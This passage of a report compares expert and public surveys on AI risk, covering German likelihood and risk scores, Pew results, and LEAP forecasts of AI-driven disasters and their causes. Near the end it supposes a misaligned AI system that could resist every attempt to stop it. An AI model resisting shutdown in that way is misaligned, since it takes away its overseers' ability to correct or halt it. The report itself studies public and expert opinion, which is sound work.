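The sample therefore resembles academic AI research more than the field of AI safety. In another survey, safety researchers were far less confident than academics that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, so a panel of safety researchers might well have given loss of control a higher score than the German public did.

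The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. The experts were younger, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51 for the public, and 78% of them were men, compared with 48% of the public. The experts read the statements in English, while the public read them in German. Even a good translation can make a phrase such as "considers humans as a threat" sound more or less sinister.

Both groups also answered before the AI agent break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some experts' views on loss of control.

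### Expecting independent AI without expecting to lose control

The experts may have been more likely than the public to expect AI to act independently, even though they were less likely to expect it to escape control. They rated the likelihood of AI making independent decisions that affect our lives at 56.9, compared with the public's 33.6. Many of them apparently believe a machine can make decisions by itself and still remain under human control, much as a bank can let software approve loans and withdraw that permission later.

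An expert might read "autonomous AI agents" in Quinnipiac's question as ordinary software that works without constant supervision, while someone else might imagine a machine that no one can stop.

The public was much less sceptical than experts about AI becoming conscious (−10.7 vs. −51.7). If people think an AI system must be conscious before it can act against humanity, this could partly explain why they also thought loss of control more likely than experts did.

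Experts also gave a higher likelihood score to an elite influencing AI (52.2 vs. 27.8), which fits the idea that they see people as the main source of trouble. But the margin of error for a difference between the groups on a single statement is roughly 28 points, so chance could explain both this difference and the one on independent decisions. Influence by an elite also isn't always misuse, since a few companies could shape AI to suit their customers without wanting to harm anyone.

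Experts' risk scores are no better than the public's as a measure of how bad a disaster would be. Brauner and colleagues separately asked people to assume each development came true and rate it from negative to positive. Experts rated the destruction of humanity at −80.8, one of the most negative ratings in the survey, but gave it a risk score of only 30.7, below those for job losses (46.4) and AI supervising people's private lives (64.7). They may have scored the risk low because they didn't expect it to happen, although their likelihood and risk scores were almost unrelated across all 71 statements (a correlation of 0.04).

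Even on the scale from negative to positive, experts gave criminal misuse a score of −92.1, which was 11 points worse than the end of humanity. With so few ratings, chance could explain that difference. The public also rated criminal misuse worse, by a wider margin that is harder to attribute to chance.

### Concern about misuse in the United States

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the American public was more likely than American experts to be extremely or very concerned about two forms of misuse. About two thirds of the experts had this level of concern about people using AI to impersonate others, and 60% had it about data misuse.

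Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 from a panel it had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. It surveyed the experts that summer and autumn.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the German results. Experts there were clearly more likely to expect criminal misuse, but their risk score for it was only 9 points higher than the public's, well within the margin of error. A person can be certain that criminals will use AI and still not be very worried, for example because banks usually refund stolen money.

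The experts worried about misuse even though they were more positive about AI in general than the public. In Pew's survey, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. Experts were also much less worried than the public about job losses (25% vs. 56%). Since about two thirds of experts were highly concerned about impersonation, many experts who like the technology must still fear what others will do with it.

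But the experts were at least as concerned as the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% compared with 66%). This can happen without anyone intending harm, for example when a chatbot invents a medical fact. Pew's questions on specific concerns don't include AI acting on its own to harm people, so they can't be used to compare concern about misuse with concern about autonomous AI in either group.

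Pew also found that 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts, the figure was 60% for those at colleges and universities and 39% for those at private companies, a much larger gap than the one between experts and the public. People who work in industry may know more about its precautions, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers and colleagues.

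A small interview study by Jensen and colleagues (2024), which Brauner and colleagues summarise, also found agreement between 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups thought that AI systems reflect the values and biases of their creators, and participants also criticised the pursuit of profit in AI development. These complaints are about the people who make AI, but not necessarily about misuse, because a biased developer may not intend to harm anyone.

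### Forecasting a disaster of a fixed size

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids one weakness of the German study by specifying how large the disaster has to be. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, whose experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, who were chosen for their unusual accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

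In the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, participants estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. Multiplying this by each group's probability that the event would happen gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. These figures are rough because the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median forecast.

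The forecasters also said what they thought would cause the event. Their answers don't divide neatly between misuse and autonomous AI.

| Expected cause | How commonly forecasters expected it | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure | Most common | Usually an accident |
| Cyberattacks | Most common | Misuse if a person orders the attack, autonomous AI harm if nobody does |
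| Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems | Next most common | War, misuse or an accident, depending on who orders what |
| Transport accidents | Less common | Accident |
| Deliberate human weaponisation of AI | Less common | Misuse |

Suppose a bank's AI system writes a faulty software update that stops payments across a country for a week. Nobody misused the system, and it didn't pursue a goal of its own. Someone who considers this the most likely disaster has no good answer to Quinnipiac's question. They might choose autonomous agents, because an AI system made the error, or human use, because the bank trusted the system too much.

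Military systems are just as hard to classify. If an officer orders an AI-guided drone to bomb a crowded market, a human intends the harm. But if the drone misidentifies the market as a barracks, the deaths are an accident, even though a human started the attack.

Deliberate weaponisation, the only cause in the table that is misuse by definition, was among the less common answers. This doesn't show that forecasters thought misuse unlikely, because most cyberattacks are misuse too. Misuse might have come first if the institute had combined weaponisation with cyberattacks that people order, but we can't tell because the summary ranks the causes without giving the number of forecasters who chose each.

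None of the five causes is specifically a misaligned system pursuing its own goals. A forecaster who expected such a system to cause a disaster could have chosen cyberattacks or military systems, depending on how it would do the damage.

Errors were prominent here, as in the Civiqs survey, where mistakes and false information were the most common complaint. However, the institute's summary describes the causes that "forecasters" expected without separating experts from the public, so it shows that the groups disagreed about the chance of a harmful event, but not whether they disagreed about its cause.

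### Misuse that doesn't come as a single event

The LEAP question may understate the harm people expect from misuse, because much of that harm would come from many small crimes rather than one disaster. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted they would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many respondents thought AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, would be a main reason for the increase.

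If a million people each lost $50,000 to fraudsters using AI, the total would be $50 billion, but most people wouldn't call it an event. To qualify on cost alone, one event would have to do almost five times as much damage as all the cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2025. This helps reconcile the LEAP and German results, because someone can be certain that criminals will misuse AI and still expect the first very large disaster to be an accident.

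People could also use AI for political repression, which can do great harm without any attack that meets LEAP's threshold. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more countries to become authoritarian argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

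### Why the public gave a lower forecast

The 35% figure seems to conflict with two other studies. In the German study, the public was more inclined than experts to expect loss of control and the end of humanity. In a study of American voters and AI experts mentioned in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), the public considered societal-scale risks more likely and more impactful than the experts did.

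The size of the harm may explain much of this. An accident that kills 50 people is a tragedy but doesn't threaten society. Experts may find it easier to think of ways AI could cause such an accident, while the public thinks first of the end of humanity and considers it unlikely.

Another possible reason is that people who expect AI to improve faster also expect more harm from it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in surveys by the AI company Anthropic, 91% of its staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If LEAP's experts also expect faster progress than the public does, that could explain their higher forecast.

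In the German study, the public gave AI becoming more intelligent than humans a likelihood score of 17.6, compared with −5.9 among experts, and also thought loss of control was more likely. This explanation could therefore account for both results, but it is a guess. Anthropic's staff and LEAP's experts are different groups, and the German difference in expected intelligence is small enough to be due to chance.

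### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

Participants also forecast a much larger AI-related catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's population would die within five years. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Even with rapid progress, experts thought this catastrophe far less likely by 2050 than the smaller event overall.

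The published summary lists expected causes only for the smaller event, and these may not apply to the larger one. A transport accident can kill 50 people, but hardly 800 million. Deliberate weaponisation and misaligned systems could matter much more at that scale, since an engineered virus could spread around the world and a misaligned system could resist every attempt to stop it.

Experts disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all risk of a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who attributed a larger share to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Experts who gave AI a smaller share saw other causes as substantial dangers in their own right.

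That disagreement affects what the forecasts show about blame. Suppose two governments fight a nuclear war after an AI system gives one of them a false warning of attack. A forecaster who sees AI as part of every path to catastrophe would probably call this an AI catastrophe, while another might call it a nuclear war that people chose to fight.
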